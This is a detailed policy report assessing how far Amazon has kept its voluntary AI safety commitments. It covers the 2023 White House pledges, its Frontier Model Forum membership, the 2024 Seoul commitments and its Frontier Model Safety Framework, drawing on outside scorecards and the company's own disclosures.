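# Amazon's voluntary AI safety commitments and how far it has kept them

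## Amazon in 2023 and the White House commitments it signed

Amazon has made public promises about the safety of its most capable AI models on three occasions. On 21 July 2023 it and six other companies made eight voluntary promises to the US government on safety, security and trust (the White House commitments). On 20 May 2024 the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), a non-profit through which large AI developers work together on safety, announced that Amazon had become a member. The next day Amazon was among 16 companies that signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) (the Seoul commitments), promising to publish a safety framework for severe risks.

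All three pledges concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Each pledge sets that threshold slightly differently, and the difference matters a good deal for Amazon.

### Developer and host

Amazon develops its own AI models and sells access to other companies' models. Its own models are the Titan family in 2023, Nova from December 2024 and Ergo from December 2026. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers both kinds through a service called Bedrock, where customers pick a model and send requests over the internet to Amazon's computers, which run it. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, quotes an Amazon executive on models "built by Amazon or by our partners".

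A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter what users do with the model and cut off their access. It loses that control if a copy leaks or if it chooses to release an open-weights model, such as Ergo, whose weights anyone may download. Red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it fail or do harm.

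The eight July 2023 commitments do not distinguish between developing a model and hosting one, and none expressly covers models that a company sells on behalf of others. It is therefore unclear what, if anything, Amazon promised about most of what Bedrock offers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, criticise this one-size-fits-all approach and recommend separate commitments for different roles in the supply chain.

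### The eight commitments

The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), gives each commitment a one-sentence headline and a paragraph of detail, and most of the concrete duties are in those paragraphs.

1. Red teaming. Companies test their models by attack, using their own staff and independent experts, for every major release in scope. They must give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons (the list omits nuclear ones), to hacking, to what a model can do with tools or physical systems, to whether it can copy itself, and to societal harms such as bias. They also promise to publish their testing procedures.

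2. Information sharing. The firm duty here is to set up or join a forum that develops common safety standards. Such a forum "can" then pass around news of dangerous capabilities and of attempts to get past safeguards, but companies promise only to "work toward" that exchange.

3. Protection of weights. A company treats its unreleased weights as it would its most valuable trade secrets. Only staff who need them for their job get access, the weights stay in a secure environment, and a detection programme watches for insiders who might steal or leak them. The word "unreleased" matters for a model like Ergo, since a company that chooses to publish weights does not break this promise. The fact sheet of the same day, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), does add a condition: companies agree that weights should go out only on purpose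 and after they have considered the security risks.

4. Reporting of flaws by outsiders. Companies pay bounties or offer prizes to people who find weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour by the model. Alternatively they may add their AI systems to a bug bounty programme they already run, which for a large software company is a small step.

5. Marking AI-made content. Images, video and audio from a system in scope should carry a watermark (a signal hidden in the content) or provenance data (a record of where the file came from), and the company should offer a tool that checks whether its system made a given item. Text is not included. Neither is anything easy to tell from reality, or the stock voice of a digital assistant.

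6. Public reporting. Each significant new release in scope comes with a published report on the model's safety evaluations, its serious limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may hold back findings on dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible.

7. Research on societal risk. Companies "commit generally" to strengthening their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. Wang and colleagues pick this out as the clearest case of vague drafting and ask what would count as satisfactory protection of children.

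8. Society's greatest challenges. This one is a promise to build things. Companies support AI research on problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats, help to train students and workers, and help citizens understand the technology.

Outsiders can check the sixth commitment most directly, by seeing whether a report exists. Wang and colleagues point out that companies never promised to publish any evidence that they were keeping most of the others, so a company that fully keeps its insider-threat promise may look the same from outside as one that ignores it.

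### What Amazon told the public that day

Amazon published its own statement on 21 July. It lists all eight commitments in words close to the official headlines, with the marking of AI content moved up to third place. It omits the paragraphs of detail, including the agreements to bring in independent experts, test whether models can copy themselves, run an insider-threat programme and publish a report with each major release. Such omissions are ordinary in a press statement and do not change what Amazon agreed to. Amazon wrote that it "welcomes" and "supports" the commitments, and in a post the following week it wrote that it had signed them.

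Most of the statement describes things Amazon was already doing. It cites the filters around Titan that screen out hate speech, profanity and violence, a tool that measures bias, and a coding assistant that scans for security flaws. It also cites the AI Service Cards, short public documents introduced in 2022 on the uses and limits of Amazon's AI services. The cards are a plausible start on the sixth commitment. The Titan filters have little to do with the weapons and hacking risks listed first in the first commitment, and the statement gives no example of a test for those risks. Amazon also described the commitments as "aligned with" its existing approach, so it is hard to tell from the statement what the company expected to do differently. Wang and colleagues recommend progress reports partly to show whether a pledge changed anything.

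### Which Amazon models are in scope

The July text opens by limiting any commitment that mentions particular models to models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

This limit applies to five of the eight commitments. The detailed paragraphs on red teaming, model weights, third-party reporting of vulnerabilities, marking AI-generated content and public reporting refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope". The paragraphs on information sharing, societal risk and society's challenges do not use this wording, so they apply to Amazon whatever models it makes.

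The other five commitments exclude Titan by name, as it stood in July 2023. Amazon therefore did not commit to red teaming or safety reports for the models it had when it signed. What it committed to for later models depends on what the word "current" means.

If "current" means July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4's level that summer, and every serious developer eventually passes it. Ergo is well above that level. Amazon (2026) measured a 65.4% success rate for Ergo, against 55.3% for GPT-5.5, a far later OpenAI model than GPT-4, on software tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses and kept out of the training data. Nova came out nearly a year and a half after the pledge, when the field had moved well past GPT-4's original level, so its stronger versions are probably in scope too. The threshold for image generators was DALL-E 2, which was low even in July 2023.

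If "current" means the frontier on the day a new model is released, Ergo does not qualify, because on the same tasks Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached 85.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 80.8%. Ergo scored slightly higher than both on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, but the clause concerns overall power. Nova very likely would not qualify either. On this reading, the five model-specific commitments would never apply to a company that always releases the second-best model, which would be an odd result for a safety pledge.

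The fixed date seems the more natural reading. Amazon described the commitments as covering "future" models more powerful than any "currently released" ones, which most readers would take to mean released by July 2023. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* also took them to apply to the next generation of models. The Frontier Model Forum reported that, to join, Amazon had to show it was deploying frontier models or actively building toward them, so it would be awkward for the company to claim that none of its models ever came close to the threshold.

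When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the administration changed which models the model-specific commitments cover. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applies them to any model more powerful than the signer's own most advanced one. This covers companies well behind the frontier, to which the July wording might never have applied. Other parts of the September text are less strict. It makes red teaming and information sharing subject to privacy law and contracts, limits the list of test areas to those relevant to the model, and states that responsibilities differ by role.

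| Amazon model | Stronger than the frontier of July 2023 | Stronger than the frontier at its own release | Stronger than Amazon's previous best (September text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, as of 2023 | Out | Out | Out |
| Nova, from December 2024 | Probably in | Probably out | In, for the strongest version |
| Ergo, December 2026 | In | Out | Probably in |

The last cell is only "probably" because Amazon's benchmark table for Ergo has no column for Nova. Amazon signed in July, so the September test does not strictly apply to it. But Wang and colleagues describe the change as modifying the commitments' scope, and they drew on both versions when they chose to judge every signer by its flagship model. Under either the September test or the fixed-date reading of the July version, Amazon's promise to test and report on models very likely covers its best models since late 2024.

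### Legal force, and what happened after January 2025

The commitments are not legally binding. The White House set no penalty for breaking them and, as Wang and colleagues stress, created no way to monitor whether companies kept them. Fortune's Associated Press story, *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. ...* (2023), noted that the announcement did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. It also quoted James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, who expected that many companies would not "walk the walk".

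The commitments have one indirect route to enforcement, through the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of its founding statute, and that it has treated broken public promises as deceptive. Such a case against Amazon would be hard to build, because the agency would have to show that a particular model was in scope and that the company failed to meet commitments that rarely specify how much is enough. A missing report on a model plainly above the 2023 frontier would be the easiest target.

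The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a bridge to government action. Nobody specified which country's regulations would count or who would decide when that point had been reached. It is therefore unclear whether the European Union's AI Act, which has since introduced binding rules, could end the commitments made to the White House.

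President Biden's executive order on AI followed in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on taking office in January 2025. Wang and colleagues note that the rescission did not undo the commitments. However, the administration that had promised to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities was no longer in office. Its web pages are now an archive labeled "frozen in time".

After that, it was largely up to each company whether to keep acknowledging the pledge. Anthropic took the commitments off its website in early 2025, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), and its co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still meant to honour them. In 2024 Amazon had praised the White House commitments as a model of cooperation between companies and government. By March 2026 its main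 page on responsible AI, *Our approach*, named the Forum and another industry partnership but not the White House commitments. The omission from one web page is weak evidence of any change in Amazon's position and does not amount to a withdrawal.

Amazon made much the same promises again at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, includes a paragraph in which the signers affirm all eight items in condensed form as current best practice. That paragraph has no clause ending it when regulation arrives, and it applies to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

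## Amazon's record on the White House commitments and in the Frontier Model Forum

Wang and colleagues did the most thorough check on the White House commitments, scoring all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. Amazon scored 66.7%, tying with Meta for fifth place behind OpenAI (83.3%), Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). IBM came next with 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The published paper gives the average as 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results. An earlier preprint gives 52.3%, but Amazon's score is the same in both versions.

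### How Amazon earned its score

The scorers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to an excerpt from the White House text. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The Amazon model they judged was Nova, released in December 2024.

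In an appendix to the preprint, Wang and colleagues give a reason for each of Amazon's 30 scores.

| Commitment | Points | What Amazon got credit for | What it missed, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 1 of 3 | Testing by its own staff | Testing by outsiders (no evidence found); coverage of every listed risk (nothing on self-replication or tool use) |
| Information sharing | 3 of 4 | Sharing with companies; joining a forum; belonging to a forum that shares information on risks | Sharing with governments (no evidence found) |
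| Protection of weights | 1 of 3 | Published security practices for weights on AWS | Insider-threat programme (nothing specific to Nova); access only for staff who need it (no evidence found) |
| Reporting by outsiders | 1 of 2 | AI included in its existing bug bounty | Separate bounties, contests or prizes (no evidence found) |
| Marking AI content | 4 of 4 | Audio; images and video; a detection tool; work on industry standards | None |
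| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | Capabilities; limitations; suitable uses; unsuitable uses; safety evaluations; societal risks | Results of adversarial testing (methods described, results left out) |
| Research on societal risk | 3 of 4 | Safety research; privacy research; child protection | Empowering trust and safety teams (staff training only) |
| Society's challenges | 1 of 3 | Free AI courses | Research on major problems (the examples were commercial services); helping citizens understand AI (no evidence found) |

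Five of Amazon's ten misses are on indicators that few or no companies met. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for covering all the listed risks or for sharing information with government, and only Anthropic got credit for an insider-threat programme. Only Google and Inflection got the point for trust and safety teams, and no company got the one for helping citizens understand AI. Amazon's single point on protecting model weights also compares well, since 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

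The other five misses are more informative about Amazon, because more of its competitors avoided them. The most serious is probably the missing red-teaming results, which companies are explicitly asked to publish under the sixth commitment.

### What the score can and cannot show

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public document, not that Amazon broke a promise. Nor does a point mean that anyone checked Amazon's conduct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Nine of Amazon's 20 points rest at least partly on a single 2024 blog post by the company about its own progress, so a company that did the same work but wrote less about it would have scored lower.

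Amazon also got four of its 20 points for belonging to organisations or lacking a product. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum, because they all belonged to a consortium set up by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Amazon's other two points for information sharing came from its membership of the Frontier Model Forum, without any example of information it had shared. It got the point for marking AI-generated audio because Nova could not produce audio.

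At least one of Amazon's zeros looks too harsh. The scorers found "no relevant evidence" that Amazon used outside red teamers, but in explaining another score they noted that Amazon's technical report on Nova described both internal and external red teaming. They did require more than a passing mention, and Apple, which also reported outside participants, got no point because its documents did not describe a detailed programme. But Cohere got the point for taking part in a public red-teaming challenge, which is not a demanding standard.

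Amazon's score also depends on how the commitments are weighted. Public reporting has seven indicators and reporting by outsiders has two, so the total favours companies that publish a lot of documentation. If each of the eight commitments counts equally, Amazon's score falls to 61%, slightly below Meta's 63% in the preprint's figures.

Small gaps between companies therefore mean little. The two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company, and only two indicators separate Amazon from Microsoft. The four-indicator gap between Amazon and IBM is somewhat firmer. Amazon seems to have documented more than most signers and less than the leaders.

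An earlier check reached broadly similar conclusions about the industry. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signers what they had done in the year since the pledge, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, her article found progress on red teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing, reporting by outsiders and public reporting. She relied on the companies' own brief answers, so her check was no closer to an audit.

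### What Amazon has disclosed since

Three later sets of answers from Amazon fill some of the gaps. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signers for statements to use in a review it planned to publish in February 2025. Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon on 28 January. Amazon also answered a questionnaire for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a ranking by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), and a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD hosts under the G7's code of conduct for AI developers.

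The Brennan Center had asked companies to address the commitments by number. Google did so, including on the protection of model weights, while Amazon answered in general terms. Amazon's passage on security covers encryption, private network connections and certification for its cloud customers, but not how it protects the weights of its own models. The reply is more useful on red teaming. Schrantz wrote that Amazon had worked with other companies on methods for testing weapons risks and a model's ability to deceive.

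**Outside testing.** In its answers for Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, which covers Nova Premier, a model released in April 2025, Amazon named six outside evaluators. They include the consultancy Deloitte and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. Amazon also stated that it pays its evaluators. Stanford's graders gave Amazon a point for the list but withheld another because it did not disclose the terms, such as who decides whether the results are published. The list is still much better evidence than Wang and colleagues had, and Amazon would very likely now get the point on their indicator.

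**Insider threats.** This case is harder to settle. Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, two months after the cut-off, with an appendix on the company's security practices. Stanford's graders accepted the appendix as disclosure of measures against the theft of weights, but their indicator covers more than insider threats, so a company could meet it without mentioning insiders.

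The G7 questionnaire asks directly whether the organisation has an insider-threat detection programme. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) does not answer yes or no, but describes the company's security in general terms and refers readers to the Framework and its appendix.

Whether that earns the point depends on how strictly one reads the indicator. Anthropic got the point because a security policy indicated that an insider-risk programme existed, so a similar statement from Amazon should be enough. But the scorers turned Amazon down for lack of evidence "specific to Nova", and Amazon describes the appendix as covering security across the whole company, so by that standard the zero would stand. The standard seems too strict, since a company-wide programme would presumably cover the people who work on Nova. One more point would raise Amazon's total only to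 70%, still behind Microsoft.

**Bug bounties.** Amazon told Stanford that its bounty programme covers its generative AI models and applications. The programme's rules forbid participants from sharing findings with any third party, and Amazon has not disclosed whether it would take legal action against researchers who test its models in good faith. Wang and colleagues warn that fear of legal reprisal can deter researchers. Amazon's description mentions only security vulnerabilities, but the White House commitments also include rewarding reports of unsafe model behaviour.

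Amazon released a speech model, Nova Sonic, in April 2025. That October, it reported to the G7 process that all speech from the model carries a nearly imperceptible watermark.

Amazon told Stanford CRFM that it does not coordinate evaluations with any government body or AI safety institute. Stanford CRFM awarded a point for this answer because its index rewards disclosure, even when a company discloses that it does nothing. The same answer counts against Amazon on the White House commitment, although companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information with governments. Amazon does report exchanging information on cyber threats with government agencies and taking part in work organised by US standards bodies, which is useful but different from letting a government test a model or see unpublished results about its dangers.

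Amazon gave Stanford numerical results on Nova Premier for severe risks and harmful content, but none for fairness, robustness or privacy, so it lost the point for evaluating risks. For the White House commitment on public reporting, the missing fairness results matter most, because the text includes fairness and bias among the subjects of a safety report, though it does not require numbers.

**Society's challenges.** Wang and colleagues had rejected Amazon's examples as commercial services, but the G7 report includes better ones, such as a fellowship with UNESCO that funds early climate projects using generative AI. The report also lists £5 million for an AI alignment research project led by the UK's AI Security Institute, which is relevant to the commitment to safety research.

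The overall score in Stanford's index is a poor measure of whether Amazon kept the pledge. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40.69 out of 100 for the 13 companies, but many of its indicators cover things the White House did not ask for. Amazon earned only 3 of 20 points on training data, for example, and none of the eight commitments requires a company to disclose its training data.

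Asked in the 2025 questionnaire to list its commitments to governments, Amazon named the G7 code and the AI safety summits but left out the White House commitments. Stanford's graders withheld the point because of the omission. In March 2026, Amazon's responsible AI page also left out the White House commitments.

### What Forum membership involves

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, the same month as the pledge. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The second commitment, to set up or join such a body, has no deadline, so Amazon did not break it by joining ten months later.

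The Forum admits companies that develop frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to its joint work. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, including Amazon, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. The White House commitments did not require such sharing.

The Forum also publishes guidance, including technical reports, cited by Wang and colleagues, on how to assess dangerous capabilities and put safety frameworks into practice. It has also issued advice on measuring the computing power used to train a model. Stanford's questionnaire refers companies to that advice in a sample answer, but Amazon did not disclose how much computing power it used to train Nova Premier.

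Amazon's own contribution is much harder to identify. Schrantz mentions its membership and describes the Forum's purpose. In its G7 report, Amazon calls the Forum and similar bodies an opportunity to share findings and adopt other companies' recommendations, but gives no example of either. Amazon was also not among the creators of the Forum's best-known project, a fund for independent safety research that started with $10 million. In its reply in the Brennan Center's correspondence, Google credits the fund to the founding members and philanthropic donors.

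Some of this silence is expected, because companies will share details of a dangerous flaw only if the details stay private. As a result, the public could see little difference between an active member and a passive one. Amazon could still say how often it shares information, or name the Forum reports it helped write, without revealing anything sensitive.

### Why Forum members scored highest

The Forum's six members had the six highest scores in the study, averaging 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The study cannot show that membership made them better at keeping their promises.

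The scoring itself creates a small part of the gap, since all six members got two points for information sharing largely because they belonged to the Forum. Without those two indicators, the gap would still be roughly 30 percentage points.

Selection probably explains more of the Forum members' higher scores than membership does. Companies that meet the Forum's entry criteria are likely to have more safety staff and publish more documents whether or not they join. All six members were also among the first seven signers of the White House commitments, so they had longer to prepare than most of the others. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the Forum and scored 36.7%, but one company provides little basis for comparison.

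The study also has only one score per company, from the end of 2024, so it cannot show whether any company improved after joining the Forum. Amazon had been a member for only seven months by then. Several of Amazon's points for public reporting came from its AI Service Cards, a format older than the Forum.

Membership may still have helped. The Forum wrote its technical reports partly to make voluntary commitments easier to follow, and regular contact with competitors' safety teams could plausibly raise a company's standards. To detect such an effect, researchers would need scores from before and after Amazon and Meta joined, and scores for similar companies that did not join.

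## The Seoul commitments and the framework Amazon wrote to meet them

In the Seoul commitments, Amazon and the other signers promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. This pledge is easier to check than most of the White House ones because it required a published document. Amazon researchers Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* that the company published its Framework as part of the Paris summit, so it met the deadline.

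Several other signers have not published a framework. The original 16 were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 companies had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signers without one, including Mistral and Inflection. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on devices.

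### What the signers promised

AGORA's copy of the commitments has eight numbered paragraphs. Companies promise to assess a frontier model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training (I). They also promise to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close a model is to crossing one (II). They should explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations and take input from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate. They promise to describe how they will keep risks within the thresholds (III) and what they will do if a model reaches one (IV).

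The other four paragraphs are more general. Companies agree to keep investing in their ability to carry out the first four (V), assign roles and sufficient resources (VI), tell the public how they are implementing the commitments (VII) and explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved (VIII). A company may change its approach as the science develops, provided it tells the public what changed and why.

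Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise. Companies will further develop and deploy a model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they will not develop or deploy it at all if no mitigation can keep the risk below that level. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges the remaining risk itself, so the strictness of the promise depends on the company's framework.

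The Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a literal reading might exclude Ergo, which trails the leading closed models on Amazon's own tests. The Framework covers frontier models that Amazon develops but does not define the term. Amazon markets Ergo as a "frontier open-weights model", so it could hardly argue that the Framework does not apply.

### The three thresholds

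Amazon sets one Critical Capability Threshold in each of three areas.

| Area | Whose abilities count | What the model must be capable of |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Expert-level, interactive instruction that gives material uplift and would enable that person to reliably produce and deploy a weapon |
| Offensive cyber operations | A moderately skilled attacker, for example with undergraduate-level knowledge | Material uplift that would enable the attacker to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and to automate the development and exploitation of them |
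| Automated AI research and development | The model itself | Taking the place of human researchers and carrying out every stage, from research to deployment, without them, for frontier models that will pose severe risk (for example by speeding up work on CBRN weapons or hacking methods) |

"Uplift" means help beyond what people could get from publicly available research or tools. Researchers can measure it with an uplift study, a controlled trial in which one group has the model and another does not. Amazon does not specify how much uplift is "material", so two evaluators with the same trial results could disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

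The CBRN threshold covers only help to non-experts. A model that could help a trained virologist design a new pathogen, but could not guide a novice through every step, would not cross it. Amazon's choice has some logic, because non-experts are far more numerous and have more to gain from instruction. But the excerpts that METR collected show that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta also have levels for models that help experts or well-resourced groups develop new threats.

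The baseline for uplift could also move. Amazon gives internet search as an example of an existing tool but does not say whether other companies' AI models count. If they do, the threshold becomes harder to cross each time a competitor releases a more helpful model. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline that excludes generative AI.

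In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report a concern among researchers that companies using relative standards of this kind could loosen them together. They also cite the Forum's counterargument that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards.

### From testing to release

Amazon tests its frontier models during training and before deployment, and retests a deployed model before any major update that could meaningfully increase its capabilities. The maximal capability evaluation measures the most a model can do in each area. It can combine automated benchmarks, red teaming by Amazon's staff and outside specialists, and uplift studies, because Amazon expects that one test will rarely be enough.

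If a model reaches a threshold, Amazon adds protections and then runs a safeguards evaluation to check whether they are adequate. If they are not, for example because malicious users can still reliably access the dangerous capability, Amazon will not deploy the model until it has found and added better ones.

There are two kinds of protection. Safety measures stop users from drawing out the dangerous capability. Amazon's examples include removing hazardous training data, training the model to behave safely, filtering requests and answers, and making the model resistant to harmful fine-tuning (further training by a customer). Security measures keep unauthorised people away from the weights and the filters. Only members of approved permission groups who log in with hardware security tokens can access model systems or data. According to an appendix, Amazon also monitors how employees access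 sensitive resources, looking for unusual patterns, and investigates possible risks.

These passages address limits on staff access and an insider-threat programme, two protections for which Wang and colleagues had given Amazon no credit. However, the Framework mostly describes Amazon's existing security. For models that reach a threshold, the appendix refers to more advanced measures that Amazon is still designing, but it doesn't specify what kind of attacker they must withstand. Stelling and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, by contrast, ties its thresholds to security levels defined by the research institute RAND.

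The Framework has no separate rule for open-weights models, and its protections suit them poorly. Filters and defences against theft do not help once anyone can download the weights. That leaves only the protections Amazon builds in during training, which would have to be enough on their own for an open-weights model above a threshold. It is therefore very important that the maximal capability evaluation is correct before an open release.

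When a model exceeds a threshold, the testing team sends a report to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice-president whose team built the model. Amazon's senior leaders then review and approve the protections, and consider the safeguards evaluation as part of a "go/no-go decision". Amazon also promises to publish information about the model's safety and security evaluation with each launch, in a service card or similar document. Amazon sets no minimum content for this information, so a short summary without scores might be enough.

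### The two texts compared

| Seoul paragraph | What the Framework provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout the model's life | Tests during training, before deployment and before major updates | An assessment before training, which the Seoul text requires only "as appropriate" |
| II. Set thresholds of intolerable risk | Three thresholds, with feedback from METR on the Framework | Reasons for the thresholds; separate examples of intolerable situations; a warning level below each threshold |
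| III. Explain mitigations | Lists of safety and security measures | Which measures apply at which threshold |
| IV. Act when a model reaches a threshold | No public deployment without appropriate safeguards | A promise to stop development |
| V. Keep improving | Research funding, academic partnerships and work through the Forum | Targets or dates, which the Seoul text does not require |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | Named recipients for reports, approval by senior leaders and a yearly review | Any statement about resources |
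| VII. Be transparent | Evaluation information with each launch | Minimum content; a promise to give governments fuller test results |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | METR's feedback, outside red teamers and academic partners | Whether anyone outside Amazon checks that it follows the Framework |

The gaps under paragraph II are among the clearest. Amazon does not explain why it chose these three areas or set the thresholds where it did, although it could argue that the thresholds themselves describe intolerable situations. On paragraph VIII, Amazon's answers in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* add little. It told the OECD that it uses independent expertise "where appropriate" and listed partnerships that also appear in its own framework.

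Amazon promises to withhold a model until its safeguards are adequate, but it could keep training that model or a more capable successor in the meantime. There is a reasonable case for allowing this, since most misuse requires access to the model, developers need a working model to test safeguards on, and the Seoul commitments rule out development only in extreme cases. But some dangers, such as theft of the model's weights, can arise before release. The Framework requires security measures once Amazon finds that a model has reached a threshold, but it does not require Amazon to pause development while it puts them in place.

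As of December 2025, METR had found conditions for halting development in eight of the 12 published policies, but not in Amazon's. In February 2026, according to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, so Amazon's position is now somewhat less unusual.

It is unclear whether the Framework covers models used only by Amazon's own staff or by a few selected customers. Its opening summary and governance rules refer to models that Amazon deploys or releases "publicly", while other passages simply use "deploy". Amazon can fairly argue that internal use is less risky because its employees are far fewer than the public and it vets and monitors them. That argument does not work for automated AI research, because a company with a model that could do such research would probably want to use it in its own laboratories first. The Framework does not clearly require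 approval for that use.

Amazon's research threshold is very high because it requires full automation. A model that let ten researchers do the work of a hundred would not reach it, because the work would still need those ten. Some competitors set thresholds for acceleration instead. One of OpenAI's is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, while Google DeepMind's refers to substantial acceleration over historical rates. Amazon's threshold has the advantage that ordinary coding help will not trigger it, and full automation may be easier to recognise than a change of pace. But Amazon has no lower level at which it must prepare, so it could reach the threshold with little warning.

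Leaving approval to Amazon's leadership does not breach the Seoul text, which requires internal accountability but not an outside veto. It is also common practice. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's leadership and two senior Anthropic executives made the final decisions under those companies' frameworks. But a committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and the board can reverse them, while Anthropic's board receives the safety reports. Amazon's Framework does not mention the company's board, and one of the three people who receive the report is the executive responsible for the team that built the model. The chief security officer and legal counsel may provide some check, but neither has an explicit veto.

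The Framework excludes models that other companies build and Amazon hosts. This is consistent with the Seoul text, under which each company makes promises about its own models, and the developer is usually better placed to test a model during training and change it. The arrangement works less well when the developer has no framework, as was true of the six signers on METR's list and of Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed. If Amazon hosts a model from such a company, that model may not be subject to any published threshold.

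### How outsiders rate the Framework

In its December 2025 comparison, METR checked the 12 policies for nine common elements. Amazon's Framework has eight, lacking only the conditions for halting development, and six companies have all nine. METR recorded whether each element was present but did not assess its quality. It had also given Amazon feedback while the company was writing the Framework, so it is not fully independent.

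Stelling and colleagues, who work with the risk-management group SaferAI, graded the same 12 companies' frameworks much more severely. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Part of the assessment | Amazon | Median | Highest company score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 11% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 16% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
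| Treating risks | 23% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 21% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

Amazon did best on security, scoring 74%, the highest of any company. The score reflected nearly three pages of detail and Amazon's use of formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that critical software behaves as intended. Amazon also got 75% for its procedure for deciding on release, but zero for internal audit. The main criticisms were that it had only one threshold per area and did not explain why it left out persuasion and loss of control (the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system).

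The researchers graded only the written frameworks, against a standard they deliberately set above what any AI company meets, so the 18% doesn't measure how far Amazon kept its Seoul promise. A framework that matched the best company on every criterion would still get only 54%. The score will also be too low for a company that does more than it writes down and too high for one that ignores its own framework. Amazon's security score in particular reflects how fully it described its existing controls, many of which protect all of AWS.

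### Revisions since February 2025

Amazon promised to revisit the Framework at least once a year and update it as necessary, so the first review was due by February 2026. There is no public sign of a new version. In December 2025, METR's list had a "last updated" entry for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but not for Amazon. In January 2026, Krishna and colleagues were still testing Nova 2.0 Lite under the version from the Paris summit.

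The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists five companies that published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Amazon is not among them, but the list is a short set of highlights, so its absence is weak evidence that it did nothing.

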